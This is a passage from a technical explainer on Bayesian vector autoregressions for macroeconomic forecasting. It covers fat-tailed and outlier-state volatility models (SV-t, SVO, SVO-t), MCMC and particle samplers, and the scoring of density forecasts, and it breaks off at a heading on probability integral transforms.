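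Both λₜ and sₜ² multiply the variance, so one large error isn't enough to tell which of them rose. But λₜ persists from month to month, while sₜ is drawn independently each month, so a run of large errors suggests that λₜ rose and an isolated one suggests that sₜ did. In April 2020 a forecaster had seen only the start of the episode, so the estimated split between the two depended heavily on the priors.

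Carriero and colleagues also considered letting the scale persist for a few months, but decided against it because macroeconomic samples are too short to separate a scale that fades slowly from ordinary movements in volatility.

### Student-t errors

One choice of scale produces the Student-t distribution, which resembles the normal but has fatter tails. Write the scale as qₜ and let its square follow an inverse-gamma distribution:

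qₜ² ~ IG(d/2, d/2)

This is the distribution of d/x, where x is a chi-squared variable, the sum of the squares of d standard normal draws. The product qₜεₜ is then a standard normal draw divided by √(x/d), which is the definition of a t variable with d degrees of freedom. With d = 40, x is usually close to 40 and the scale qₜ is close to 1. With d = 3, x is sometimes close to zero, which makes the scale very large. The scale then exceeds 2 in about 14 percent of months, exceeds 5 in about 1 percent, and is below 1 in 39 percent.

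The average of qₜ² is d/(d − 2), or 3 when d is 3, so λₜ is no longer the variance of the shock. Shang and colleagues rescale the inverse-gamma distribution so that this average is 1, which keeps λₜ comparable between models with normal and t errors.

With several series, the forecaster must decide whether they share a scale. A separate scale qⱼₜ for each equation, with its own degrees of freedom dⱼ, goes into a diagonal matrix Qₜ, and Cholesky SV becomes

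Σₜ = B⁻¹Qₜ²Λₜ(B⁻¹)′

This model is known as SV-t. The alternative is to multiply the whole covariance matrix by a single scale, which gives the errors a multivariate t distribution. Extreme values then occur at the same time in all series, even if their errors are uncorrelated.

### Rare, large outliers

The t distribution treats extreme shocks as the far end of a continuum. In a 2016 model of inflation, Stock and Watson separated them from ordinary shocks with an outlier state, which equals 1 in most periods and occasionally jumps to a value between 2 and 10. They wanted to accommodate the extreme volatility of the global financial crisis. Carriero and colleagues put an outlier state into each equation of a VAR and, according to Chan, doubled the upper limit to 20 because of the pandemic. In their SVO model, series j has

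oⱼₜ = 1 with probability 1 − pⱼ

oⱼₜ ~ uniform between 2 and 20 with probability pⱼ

With these scales in a diagonal matrix Oₜ, the covariance matrix is

Σₜ = B⁻¹Oₜ²Λₜ(B⁻¹)′

The lower limit of 2 restricts outliers to shocks well outside the normal range. With an upper limit of 20 and pⱼ equal to 1/48, the average squared scale is 4.1, and the 2 percent of months with outliers contribute three quarters of it. With Stock and Watson's upper limit of 10, the average would be 1.8. Doubling the upper limit therefore more than doubles the average variance of the shock, although the shock's behaviour in the other 98 percent of months is unchanged.

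SVO-t has both kinds of scale:

Σₜ = B⁻¹Oₜ²Qₜ²Λₜ(B⁻¹)′

The t component captures frequent, moderate outliers, and oⱼₜ captures rare, large ones. In an earlier draft, Carriero and colleagues compared the scales the models imply, using pⱼ = 1/48 for SVO, five degrees of freedom for SV-t, and pⱼ = 1/120 with nine degrees of freedom for SVO-t. At these settings, the scale exceeds 2 in about 6 percent of months under SV-t and 2 percent under each of SVO and SVO-t. It exceeds 6 in 1.6 percent of months under SVO, 0.7 percent under SVO-t and 0.04 percent under SV-t.

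The estimated total standard deviation for payrolls jumped to about 90 in April 2020 under SVO-t, even higher than under SV. But most of the jump was in the outlier scales. The persistent part, the only part that carries over into forecasts for May and later, peaked at roughly 12.

The scales enter the errors through the triangular matrix B, as jumps in λₜ do, so their effects depend on the order of the variables. In the growth and inflation example with b = 0.5 and both λ's equal to 1, a scale of 10 on the growth shock multiplies the standard deviation of the growth error by 10 and that of the inflation error by 4.6.

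### How often should extreme shocks occur?

The table compares a normal shock, a t shock with three degrees of freedom and an SVO shock with p = 1/48, all with λₜ = 1. A shock's size in standard units is its distance from zero, and the intervals are centred on zero.

| | Normal | t, d = 3 | SVO, p = 1/48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% interval | ±1.04 | ±1.25 | ±1.06 |
| 95% interval | ±1.96 | ±3.18 | ±2.12 |
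| 99% interval | ±2.58 | ±5.84 | ±6.5 |
| Chance of a shock beyond 5 | 0.0000006 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| Chance of a shock beyond 20 | Practically zero | 0.0003 | 0.002 |

A monthly series has a shock larger than five units about once every 145,000 years under the normal distribution, every five and a half years under the t distribution, and every seven years under SVO.

The t and SVO columns are close at five units but differ at smaller and larger values. The t distribution widens the whole density, including the 95 percent interval. In an estimated model, a lower λₜ would offset some of this widening, but the 95 percent interval would still be about 2.5 times as wide as the 70 percent one, compared with 1.9 times for the normal and 2.0 for SVO. SVO barely changes the middle of the density and puts its extra probability far out in the tails, so a shock beyond 20 units is about eight times as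 likely as under the t. Beyond roughly 55 units, the t again gives the higher probability, because the SVO scale can't exceed 20 while the t scale has no limit.

SV and SVO give similar 70 percent intervals one month ahead if their estimates of λₜ are the same. The intervals can differ greatly over longer horizons because the SV model can fit outliers only through λₜ, which makes its estimated λₜ more volatile.

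### How a large scale reduces an observation's weight

The scales also affect the VAR's coefficients. Carriero and colleagues illustrate this with one observation from an autoregression without an intercept, yₜ = a·yₜ₋₁ + uₜ, where the error variance σₜ² is known and the prior for a has mean a₀ and variance τ². The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the least-squares estimate, which for a single observation is yₜ/yₜ₋₁:

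E[a | data] = (1 − κ)·a₀ + κ·yₜ/yₜ₋₁,  κ = τ²/(τ² + σₜ²/yₜ₋₁²)

Suppose a₀ is 0.25, τ is 0.2, and growth was 2 last month and −10 this month, so the least-squares estimate is −5. If σₜ is 1, κ is 0.14 and the posterior mean drops from 0.25 to −0.47. If the month instead has an outlier scale of 10, σₜ² rises to 100 and κ falls to 0.0016, so the posterior mean drops only to 0.24.

The forecaster has to infer the scale qₜ from the shock. With t errors and a known λₜ, qₜ² has an inverse-gamma posterior after a shock of z standard units, and the observation's weight is the posterior mean of 1/qₜ², which equals (d + 1)/(d + z²). Under SVO, the weight depends mainly on the probability that the shock was an outlier. With p = 1/48, that probability is 2 percent for a shock of two units, 17 percent for three, 85 percent for four and 99.8 percent for five.

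| Size of shock | Weight, normal | Weight, t with d = 3 | Weight, SVO with p = 1/48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

A shock's influence on the coefficient estimates is proportional to its size times its weight. Under the normal distribution, a shock of ten units has ten times the influence of a shock of one unit. Under the t distribution with three degrees of freedom, it has only 0.4 times the influence, and under SVO about 0.1 times. The t distribution also gives less weight to shocks of two or three units, which are common in normal data, whereas SVO gives them nearly full weight and then reduces the weight sharply between three and four units.

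This protection is incomplete because a month later the outlier is on the right-hand side of the equation as yₜ₋₁, where a large value raises κ. In the example, yₜ₋₁ is −10, and if the new month's scale is 1, κ is 0.8. That one observation moves the estimate 80 percent of the way from the prior mean to its own ratio of yₜ to yₜ₋₁. The observation is very informative if the economy responds to a collapse as it does to ordinary declines, but misleading if the collapse was a lockdown and the rebound a reopening. The model gives it less weight only if the rebound was itself a large surprise. In a VAR with 12 monthly lags, the outlier remains among the regressors for a year.

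Down-weighting also leaves the outlier in the forecast's starting point. In this example, the forecast h months ahead is aʰyₜ, so an extreme yₜ makes the forecast extreme however accurate the estimate of a is.

### Priors and estimated outlier frequencies

Outliers are rare, so their probability is hard to estimate and the prior matters. Carriero and colleagues used a beta prior with the strength of ten years of monthly data. Its mean is one outlier every four years in SVO and one every ten years in SVO-t. For the degrees of freedom of the t distribution, the prior gives equal probability to every whole number from 3 to 40. Three is the lowest whole number for which the t distribution has a finite variance.

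They estimated the models on 16 monthly US series from March 1959 to March 2021. In SVO, the posterior mean probability of an outlier was 3.19 percent for real personal income and between about 0.3 and 1.1 percent for the other series. These probabilities can be converted into numbers of outliers because, under the beta prior, k outliers in T months give a posterior mean of (2.5 + k)/(120 + T). After allowing for lags, T is about 730.

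| Series | Outlier probability | Average gap between outliers | Implied outliers in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real income | 3.19% | 2.6 years | 25 |
| Payrolls and hours worked | 1.1% | 7.6 years | 7 |
| Housing starts | 0.3% | 28 years | About 0 |

The estimated outlier probability of 0.3 percent for housing starts comes almost entirely from the prior, since a series with no outliers would have an estimate of 2.5/850, or 0.29 percent. The data raised the probability above the prior mean of 2.1 percent only for real income.

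Real income is unusual because government payments can change it abruptly. Its jump in April 2020 came from transfers to households under the CARES Act, the US pandemic relief law. It fell by about 7.5 percent in February 2021 and rose by about 18.5 percent in March. It also had repeated outliers long before the pandemic.

In SVO-t, the estimated degrees of freedom were 3, the lowest value the prior allows, for about half of the series. Almost all of the posterior probability for these series must be at that limit, so the estimated tails might be even fatter if the prior allowed lower values. The estimates were above 20 for six other series, whose shocks are close to normal apart from any large outliers.

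The estimated probability of a large outlier was much lower in SVO-t than in SVO for every series, partly because the t component absorbs many of the same shocks and partly because of the prior. A series with no large outliers would have an estimate of about 0.12 percent in SVO-t, compared with 0.29 percent in SVO.

The two models also date outliers differently. For real income, SVO-t has many moderate outliers in the 1970s and 1980s, while SVO has fewer and larger ones. For returns on the S&P 500 share index, SVO has few outliers before 2020 and a more variable λₜ, whereas SVO-t has small outliers at fairly regular intervals. Because SVO has no t component, it captures moderate outliers in share prices as changes in persistent volatility. Carriero and colleagues preferred SVO-t, mainly for its density forecasts at longer horizons.

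### One outlier state for all series

In April 2020 many series had extreme values at once, which suggests using a single outlier state for all of them. Carriero and colleagues tested a version of SVO with

Σₜ = ōₜ²B⁻¹Λₜ(B⁻¹)′

where ōₜ is one number that multiplies every standard deviation. This model found outliers from March to June 2020, virtually none before the pandemic and none in late 2020 or early 2021. It had no forecasting advantage over separate outlier states.

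Before 2020, outliers were mostly confined to one or a few series. Industrial production jumped in December 1959 after a steel strike ended, and the exchange rate between the dollar and the pound had outliers in the 1970s. A common state can raise the variance of one series only by raising the variances of the other 15, which is unlikely to fit the data when their shocks are ordinary. Suppose one series has a shock of five units and the squared shocks of the other 15 average 1. With p = 1/48, the probability of an outlier is 99.8 percent if the series has its own state, but about 2 percent if all 16 share one. The shock must then be captured by the series' own λₜ, as in ordinary SV. A single shock well above five units would still trigger the common state, so the absence of common outliers before 2020 probably also reflects higher estimates of λₜ for series such as real income.

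A shared t scale has a similar drawback. With 16 series and three degrees of freedom, a shock of ten units in one series alongside 15 ordinary ones gives the whole month a weight of 0.16. The 15 ordinary observations needlessly lose most of their influence, while the outlier gets four times the 0.04 weight it would have with its own scale.

Separate states have the opposite weakness, because SVO and SVO-t treat outliers in different series as independent. If p is 1/48 for each of 16 series, at least one has an outlier in 29 percent of months, but the chance that eight or more have one in the same month is less than one in two billion, which makes the spring of 2020 almost impossible under the model. Correlated innovations to the log-volatilities allow series to become volatile together, but these increases in volatility are persistent. A density forecast from SVO may therefore be reasonable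 for each series and still understate the risk that output, employment and income all collapse in the same month. A model could contain both a common state and separate ones, but it would then have one more rare event to estimate from very few examples.

### Wider families of shocks

A shared scale makes computation much faster. *Large Bayesian VARs* (Chan, 2017; published in 2020) develops a family of models that keeps the fast computation of common SV. The family assumes that the covariance between the error of series i in period s and that of series j in period t is Σᵢⱼ·Ωₛₜ. The n × n matrix Σ describes how the n series are related, and the T × T matrix Ω describes how the scale of the errors differs across the T periods and how errors in different periods are correlated.

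Different choices of Ω produce different shocks. If Ω is diagonal with independent inverse-gamma entries, the errors are multivariate t. If the entries are exponential, the errors follow a Laplace distribution, whose tails are fatter than the normal's but much thinner than those of a t with few degrees of freedom. A Laplace shock is more than five standard deviations from zero with probability 0.0008. If the entries are exp(hₜ), where hₜ follows an autoregression, the model is common SV. Multiplying exp(hₜ) by an inverse-gamma scale gives common SV with t errors. Nonzero entries off the diagonal allow errors to be correlated over time.

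The down-weighting appears directly in the formula for the posterior mean of the coefficients:

Â = (V⁻¹ + X′Ω⁻¹X)⁻¹(V⁻¹A₀ + X′Ω⁻¹Y)

Here Y contains the data, X the lagged values, and A₀ and V the prior mean and variance. With a diagonal Ω, period t has weight 1/Ωₜₜ in every equation. This structure makes estimation fast, but it forces all the equations to discount the same periods. Chan fitted these models to 20 quarterly US series from 1959 to 2013. Common SV improved the fit the most, followed by t errors, and adding t errors to common SV improved it further. Normal shocks were therefore too thin-tailed for the data well before 2020, even with time-varying volatility.

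Karlsson and Mazur went further in 2020, using what Chan describes in the 2023 review as a finite mixture of scale mixtures of normals. Each shock comes from one of several distributions, chosen at random with fixed probabilities, and each distribution is a normal with a random scale. SVO is a simple version of this, with one component whose scale is always 1 and another whose scale is uniform between 2 and 20. All of these shocks are normal once the scales are known, so a forecaster can add them to an existing SV model by simulating the scales along with the other unknowns.

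## How are these models estimated?

Estimation alternates between the VAR coefficients and the scales and log-volatilities, treating one group as known while estimating the other. Given the scales and log-volatilities, the VAR is a regression with known error variances, and its coefficients have a normal posterior. Given the coefficients, the shocks can be computed from the data, and their sizes provide information about the scales and volatilities.

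Forecasters estimate these models with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which simulates draws from a posterior distribution too complex to compute directly. In its simplest form, Gibbs sampling, the forecaster splits the unknowns into blocks and draws each block from its distribution given the data and the latest values of the other blocks. Successive draws are correlated, but over many cycles their distribution approaches the joint posterior.

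With 16 monthly series, 12 lags and about 730 months, SVO-t has roughly 50,000 unknowns, of which only 3,088 are VAR coefficients. Most of the rest come from four values that the sampler draws for each series in each month: a log-volatility, an outlier state, a t scale and a mixture indicator, which is used to draw the log-volatilities.

### One cycle of the sampler

The table lists the steps in one valid order. Φ is the covariance matrix of the innovations to the log-volatilities, with each series' φ on its diagonal.

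| Step | Unknowns drawn | Given the data and | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | VAR coefficients | B, log-volatilities, t scales, outlier states | Normal |
| 2 | Triangular matrix B | Coefficients, log-volatilities, t scales, outlier states | Normal |
| 3 | t scales and degrees of freedom | Coefficients, B, log-volatilities, outlier states | Inverse gamma for the scales, a list of probabilities for the degrees of freedom |
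| 4 | Mixture indicators | Coefficients, B, log-volatilities, t scales, outlier states | List of 7 or 10 probabilities |
| 5 | Log-volatilities | Coefficients, B, t scales, outlier states, indicators, Φ | Normal |
| 6 | Φ | Log-volatilities | Inverse Wishart |
| 7 | Outlier states | Coefficients, B, log-volatilities, t scales, outlier probabilities | List of probabilities on a grid |
| 8 | Outlier probabilities | Outlier states | Beta |

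Step 2 uses the VAR coefficients to compute the errors u₁ₜ and u₂ₜ, then regresses u₂ₜ on u₁ₜ to get the b in u₂ₜ = b·u₁ₜ + v₂ₜ. The regression weights each month by the inverse of the variance of v₂ₜ. A model with 16 series needs 15 such regressions, with between 1 and 15 coefficients each.

In step 3, let z be a shock divided by √λₜ and by its outlier state. The squared t scale then has an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters (d + 1)/2 and (d + z²)/2, so a large z makes a large scale likely. The degrees of freedom, d, can take only 38 values, and the sampler computes the probability of each. In step 7, the sampler multiplies the prior probability of each value on a grid from 1 to 20 by the normal density of the shock at that scale, rescales the products to sum to one and draws from the result. Step 8 updates the beta prior using only the count of each series' outliers.

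Given the other blocks, the scales and outlier states are independent across months, so drawing them takes little time. Carriero and colleagues found that SVO and SVO-t take only slightly more computation to estimate than plain SV. Most of the computing time goes into drawing the coefficients. Drawing the log-volatilities requires a mathematical trick.

### Making the volatility equation linear

Divide a shock by its t scale and outlier state, and call the result wₜ. It equals √λₜ·εₜ, which is not linear in the log-volatility. Squaring both sides and taking logarithms gives

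ln wₜ² = ln λₜ + ln εₜ²

The left side of the equation is known at this point in the cycle. The right side is the log-volatility plus an error, ln εₜ². The equation is linear, and so is the random walk that the log-volatility follows. If the error were normal, standard methods for linear models could draw a whole path of log-volatilities at once. Cogley and Sargent's sampler drew them one month at a time. This explores the possible paths slowly because each month's value is closely tied to its neighbours.

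The term ln εₜ² is the logarithm of a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. Its mean is −1.27, its standard deviation is 2.22, and it has a long left tail because the logarithm of a number close to zero is very negative. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would be a poor approximation. Under it, a shock of ten standard deviations or more, which is practically impossible, would occur about once in 250 months, because the log square of a ten-standard-deviation shock is only 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. Shocks within a hundredth of a standard deviation of zero occur in 0.8 percent of months, but the approximation would give them a probability of only 0.02 percent, so such a shock would wrongly count as strong evidence of low volatility.

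Kim, Shephard and Chib (1998) replaced the distribution of ln εₜ² with a mixture of seven normals whose weights, means and variances are fixed. Omori and colleagues (2007) refined the mixture to ten components. The mixture indicator identifies which component produced a given month's ln εₜ². Once it is known, the error in the linear equation is normal with a known mean and variance. Suppose λₜ is 1 and wₜ is 0.1, so that ln wₜ² is −4.6. In the seven-part mixture, the probability is 66 percent for the component centred on −5.2, 34 percent for the one centred on −2.4, and close to zero for the other five.

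Given the indicators, the log-volatilities of one series over 730 months are jointly normal. Because they follow a random walk, each month's value depends directly only on the months before and after, so the inverse covariance matrix has just 2,188 nonzero entries out of 532,900. Programs that exploit this pattern take time proportional to the number of months and avoid the slow inversion of a general 730-by-730 matrix in every cycle. Shang and colleagues report that a good implementation made their volatility step more than ten times faster than less efficient code.

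### Why the order of the steps matters

Steps 1, 2, 3 and 7 use the exact normal density of the shocks and do not condition on the indicators. This is valid only if the sampler redraws the indicators after those steps and before it uses them in step 5.

Suppose the indicator for some month points to the component centred on −5.2 because wₜ was 0.1, and a new draw of the coefficients then changes wₜ to 1.5, so that its log square is now 0.8. If step 5 used the old indicator, it would treat 0.8 as the log-volatility plus an error of about −5.2, which suggests a log-volatility of 6 and a variance of about 400. The random walk would limit this jump, and the coefficients rarely move a shock so far in one cycle, but smaller errors of this kind would recur in every cycle and the draws would converge to the wrong distribution.

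Primiceri's 2005 algorithm had this problem. Del Negro and Primiceri (2015) corrected it in *Time Varying Structural Vector Autoregressions and Monetary Policy* by reordering the steps without changing any of them.

The seven-part mixture is also an approximation, so even a sampler that runs its steps in the right order converges to a posterior slightly different from that of the stated model.

### Drawing the coefficients one equation at a time

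With 16 series and 12 lags, the VAR has 3,072 lag coefficients. Drawing them jointly requires inverting a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix in every cycle, which takes a number of operations roughly proportional to the cube of the matrix's size, here about 29 billion. If the sampler could draw each equation separately, it would invert 16 matrices of size 192 × 192, which takes about 113 million operations. This is fewer by a factor of n², or 256, where n is the number of series.

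A constant-variance VAR with a suitable prior avoids the large matrix because all its equations have the same regressors and give each month the same weight. Under Cholesky SV, each equation weights the months by its own volatility, so the equations no longer share this structure. Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2019), in *Large Bayesian Vector Autoregressions with Stochastic Volatility and Non-Conjugate Priors*, describe this as the bottleneck that had limited most such models to three to five variables.

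Their solution used the triangular structure to draw the coefficients one equation at a time. In the growth and inflation example, the sampler first draws the growth coefficients from the growth data and computes the growth errors u₁ₜ. It then subtracts b·u₁ₜ from inflation, which leaves a regression with v₂ₜ as its only error, and draws the inflation coefficients from that regression. With more series, it handles each remaining equation in order in the same way.

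The 2019 algorithm was flawed because it ignored the information that the inflation data contain about the growth coefficients. Suppose there is a single regressor whose squares sum to 100, both λ's equal 1, b = 0.5 and the growth coefficient has a flat prior. The growth data alone give that coefficient a precision, the inverse of its variance, of 100. If the inflation coefficient has a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the inflation data add another 12.5. Without this addition, the algorithm's draws of the growth coefficient had a standard deviation about 6 percent too large.

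With a flat prior on the inflation coefficient, the inflation data would add no information about the growth coefficient, because a change in the inflation coefficient could offset any change in the growth coefficient. Omitting the inflation data therefore matters only when the priors are informative, as they are in every large BVAR. Bognanni (2022), in *Comment on "Large Bayesian vector autoregressions with stochastic volatility and non-conjugate priors"*, proved that the fast algorithm and the joint draw generally sample from different distributions.

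The correction came in the same year from Carriero, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Corrigendum to "Large Bayesian vector autoregressions with stochastic volatility and non-conjugate priors"*. Their new sampler draws the coefficients of equation j given those of all the other equations, and it uses the data from equation j and every equation below it. The precision matrix for equation j is

prior precision + sum over i ≥ j of [bᵢⱼ² · sum over t of (xₜxₜ′/λᵢₜ)]

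where xₜ contains the regressors, bᵢⱼ is an entry of B and bⱼⱼ is 1. In models with outliers, the squared scales multiply λᵢₜ. When the authors re-estimated their 2019 results with the corrected sampler, little changed.

The new sampler still reduces the leading-order operation count by a factor of n², but the measured time savings are much smaller. The table shows how long a desktop computer took to produce ten draws for a model with 13 lags.

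| Series | Joint draw | Corrected equation-by-equation sampler | Measured speed-up | n² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 13 | 400 |
| 40 | 1,182 seconds | 27 seconds | 43 | 1,600 |

The factor of n² accounts only for matrix inversions. With 20 series, 13 lags and 650 months, the inversions take on the order of 350 million operations per cycle, but computing the sums of xₜxₜ′/λᵢₜ takes almost 900 million even in an efficient program. Speed-ups also depend on how efficiently the slower method is coded. For example, a better Matlab routine cut the time for the joint draw with 20 series from 255 seconds to 33.

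At these speeds, the corrected sampler would still cut the time for 22,000 draws with 40 series from 30 days with the joint draw to 17 hours. A forecast evaluation repeats the estimation at every date from which it makes forecasts, which means 516 times for monthly forecasts from 1975 to 2017.

The correction makes successive draws more alike, because each equation's coefficients now depend on the latest draws of the other equations' coefficients. Each draw therefore adds less information, but the corrected sampler's speed more than makes up for this. In a test with equal computing time, Carriero and colleagues could run it long enough to keep only every 14th draw, and the draws they kept were much closer to independent than those from the joint method.

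### The faster route for common SV

Common SV, with Σₜ = λₜΣ, gives a month the same weight in every equation. Dividing each month's data by √λₜ turns the model into a constant-variance VAR. With a conjugate prior, meaning one that yields a posterior of the same form, all the equations can then share a single matrix inversion. For 16 series and 12 lags, the matrix is 192 × 192 and inverting it takes about 7 million operations, a sixteenth of the number needed to handle each equation separately.

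The volatility step is also more precise, because all 16 series provide information about the same λₜ. The error in the log-squared equation becomes the logarithm of a chi-squared variable with 16 degrees of freedom, and the error's standard deviation falls from 2.22 to 0.36.

The drawback is the restriction noted earlier, that the prior must treat own lags and other series' lags alike. The prior variance of the coefficient on regressor r in equation i must equal Σᵢᵢ·Vᵣ, where Vᵣ is the same in every equation. Shrinking the coefficient on lagged inflation more strongly in the growth equation therefore also shrinks it more strongly in the inflation equation, where lagged inflation is probably the best predictor available.

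This restriction may do more harm than the single volatility factor. In *Comparing Stochastic Volatility Specifications for Large Bayesian VARs* (2022), Chan compared how well the specifications fit US quarterly data in systems of different sizes. Cholesky SV and factor SV both fit better than common SV, but most of their advantage came from priors that shrink the coefficients on other series' lags more strongly than those on own lags. A forecaster who finds that common SV does worse than Cholesky SV should therefore check whether the two models had comparable priors before attributing the difference to the volatility specification.

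### Particle Gibbs

In the corrected sampler, the equations depend on each other most when their errors are highly correlated. With two equations, constant variances and flat priors, the correlation between successive draws of a coefficient equals the square of the correlation between the errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.45, successive draws have a correlation of 0.2, and 1.5 draws are as informative about the coefficient's mean as one independent draw. If the errors have a correlation of 0.95, which is plausible for five-year and ten-year Treasury yields, it takes almost 20 draws to get the same information.

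Chopin, Fulop and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian inference, on-line forecasting and model choice for large VAR models*, reduce this dependence by multiplying the whole VAR by B. With the intercepts and lag coefficients in a matrix Π, the model becomes

Byₜ = (BΠ)xₜ + vₜ

The shocks in vₜ are independent across equations, so the data for one row of BΠ contain no information about the other rows, and only the prior links them. The information in the data grows with the number of months T while the prior stays fixed, so the correlation between rows shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The sampler draws each row of BΠ and then multiplies by B⁻¹ to recover Π.

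Chan and others had earlier used the same transformation but put the prior directly on BΠ. This makes the rows fully independent, but the implied prior on the original coefficients depends on the order of the variables and can only approximate a Minnesota prior. Chopin and colleagues kept the standard prior on Π.

They also replaced the normal mixture with a particle filter. For each series, the filter starts with 100 candidate values, or particles, for the first month's log-volatility. It weights each particle by the density of that month's shock, resamples the particles in proportion to their weights, and adds random-walk innovations to get the next month's values. One particle always follows the path from the previous cycle. After the last month, the sampler works backwards through the months to pick a new path from the particles. The procedure preserves the exact posterior with as few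 as two particles, though the path changes faster with more. Because it uses no mixture indicators, the sampler's steps can run in any order.

Chopin and colleagues tested the new sampler on 15 monthly US series with nine lags, from 1970 to March 2021. They measured effective draws per second, the number of independent draws that would be as informative as one second of a sampler's output. On average, the new sampler produced about 14 times as many as the corrected equation-by-equation sampler for the coefficients and 3.4 times as many for the volatilities. For the middle half of the volatilities, the new sampler produced 0.8 to 1.2 effective draws per second, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for the equation-by-equation sampler. A few volatilities at the start of the sample mixed worse with the new sampler.

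The test changed the coefficient step and the volatility step together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. It also covered only plain SV with independent volatility innovations. The method should extend to SVO-t, because dividing the shocks by their scales gives the same equations as plain SV. The gain might differ, though, because the sampler must also separate outliers from volatility.

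### Variational and sequential methods

Variational methods replace simulation with optimisation. The forecaster chooses a family of simple distributions, usually one that treats blocks of unknowns as independent, and finds the member closest to the posterior. *Variational Bayesian Inference in Large Vector Autoregressions with Hierarchical Shrinkage* (Gefang, Koop and Poon, 2019) develops such methods for VARs with a hundred or more variables, where the computation time of MCMC limits the choice of priors and makes SV hard to include.

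The independence assumption makes the approximation too narrow. If two coefficients have a joint normal posterior with a correlation of 0.9, the standard variational approximation centres each one correctly but gives it a standard deviation only 44 percent as large as the true one. Longer computation doesn't remove this error, whereas more MCMC draws can make simulation error arbitrarily small. The effect on a forecast one month ahead may be small because most of the uncertainty comes from the shock. But if the approximation understates the uncertainty about the latest log-volatility, it also makes the tails of the forecast too thin.

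Sequential Monte Carlo avoids re-estimating the model from scratch whenever new data arrive. It keeps a large set of parameter draws and reweights each one by the probability density of the latest observation under that draw. The reweighting also produces the predictive density at the outcome in every period, which forecasters need for the log score. Eventually a few draws carry nearly all the weight, so the algorithm duplicates those, discards the others and uses MCMC steps to spread the copies out again.

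Bognanni and Zito (2020) applied this approach to a VAR in which the entries of B also change over time, so they could integrate out the fixed parameters analytically. That is impossible with a constant B and a Minnesota prior, so Chopin and colleagues ran a separate particle filter for each parameter draw, an algorithm called SMC². They used 7,500 parameter draws with 300 volatility particles each.

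Their method can also process a month in which some series are not yet published, without filling in the gaps, as long as those series are ordered last among the variables. This is useful for real-time forecasting, but the publication calendar then determines the order, which affects the forecast density.

The main drawback of SMC² is that it is hard to use with many series. The number of parameters grows with the square of the number of series, and the weights collapse faster in high dimensions, so Chopin and colleagues tried it on only four simulated series and six real ones. With four series, the algorithm needed fresh MCMC steps about every five periods, and each of those steps goes through all the data so far. The results are also noisy. Over 640 simulated periods, the cumulative log score had a standard deviation of about 2.8 across 20 runs. In the real data, the scores of models with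 two, four and six lags ended within 0.10 of each other, a difference too small to mean much given that noise.

### Software

Shang and colleagues describe three open-source R packages with the slow parts written in C++. The bsvars package gives each series its own volatility and draws the coefficients one equation at a time. The bvars package implements common SV and Chan's related models with a shared scale. The bsvarSIGNs package estimates the tightness of the prior and includes an adjustment for the pandemic months.

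The volatility step in bsvars and bvars uses the ten-part mixture and switches between the centred and non-centred forms within each cycle. Neither form always mixes better, and alternating usually works better than using either alone. Both packages offer normal and Student-t errors. The replication code that Carriero and colleagues published for their COVID-19 study covers SVO and SVO-t.

### Simulating the density forecast

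Each retained MCMC draw contains a complete set of coefficients, a matrix B, the latest log-volatilities, Φ, the degrees of freedom and the outlier probabilities. The forecaster extends each draw into the future one month at a time:

1. Draw innovations with covariance matrix Φ and add them to the log-volatilities.
2. Draw a new t scale and a new outlier state for every series from their distributions in the model.
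3. Draw standard normal values and multiply each by its √λ, t scale and outlier state to get the shocks.
4. Multiply the shocks by B⁻¹ to get the errors, and add these to the values that the VAR equations predict.

The results become lagged values for the next month. The new log-volatilities also carry over, but the t scales and outlier states do not.

The invented growth and inflation equations used earlier predicted 2.7 and 2.9 for the next period, with b = 0.5. If the latest variances are 4 and 0.25, and the innovations to their logarithms are 0.2 and −0.1, the new standard deviations are 2.21 and 0.48. With t scales of 1.3 and 0.9, no outliers, and normal draws of −0.8 and 0.5, the shocks are −2.3 and 0.2. The growth error is −2.3 and the inflation error is 0.5 × (−2.3) + 0.2, or about −0.9, so growth is 0.4 and inflation is 2.0.

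If growth instead had an outlier state of 6, its shock would be −13.8, and the same draws would give growth of −11.1 and inflation of −3.8. The outlier state would not affect volatility in the next period. But growth of −11.1 would enter the equations as a lagged value and reduce the next prediction for growth from 2.4 to 0.1.

Repeating this for every retained draw gives the predictive density. Carriero and colleagues kept 1,000 draws for each forecast, after discarding 200, and report that runs from different starting values gave similar posteriors. A thousand draws are enough to estimate the middle of a density, but very few of them fall in its tails. With an outlier probability of 1/48, only about 21 of 1,000 simulated values for next month involve an outlier in a given series, and their scales range from 2 to 20. A histogram of those values gives a poor estimate of the density at an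 extreme outcome. The forecaster can avoid this noise by computing the normal density for each possible outlier state and averaging these densities, weighted by the probability of each state. Carriero and colleagues found this particularly important for accurate scores.

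## How is a density forecast scored, and what do outliers do to the score?

An estimated model produces a whole distribution for next month, but the single outcome that follows can't show whether that distribution was right. Economists therefore judge a model on a long series of forecasts and outcomes. They check its calibration, meaning whether outcomes occur as often as the forecasts imply, and compute scores to rank it against other models. Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2016), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, stress that scores only compare models. The model with the best score may still be misspecified, which calibration checks are meant to detect.

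### Interval coverage

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside an interval with a stated probability. A 70 percent interval should contain 70 percent of outcomes, but the share in a given sample can differ considerably by chance. Clark's evaluation covers 95 quarters. With 95 independent forecasts, a correct 70 percent interval would contain between about 61 and 79 percent of outcomes in 95 percent of samples.

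Coverage does not depend on when the misses occur. The pooled interval in the earlier example contained 58 percent of outcomes in the volatile period and 93 percent in the calm one. The average of 76 percent is close to the target, although the interval was wrong in both periods.

Coverage also doesn't show whether outcomes miss the interval on one side more than the other. In one set of two-year-ahead forecasts of the federal funds rate, Clark found 70.5 percent of outcomes inside the 70 percent interval, but 27.3 percent below it and only 2.2 percent above. The forecasts were too high on average, and the interval was probably also too wide, so the two errors offset each other.

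### Probability integral transforms and Berkowitz's test

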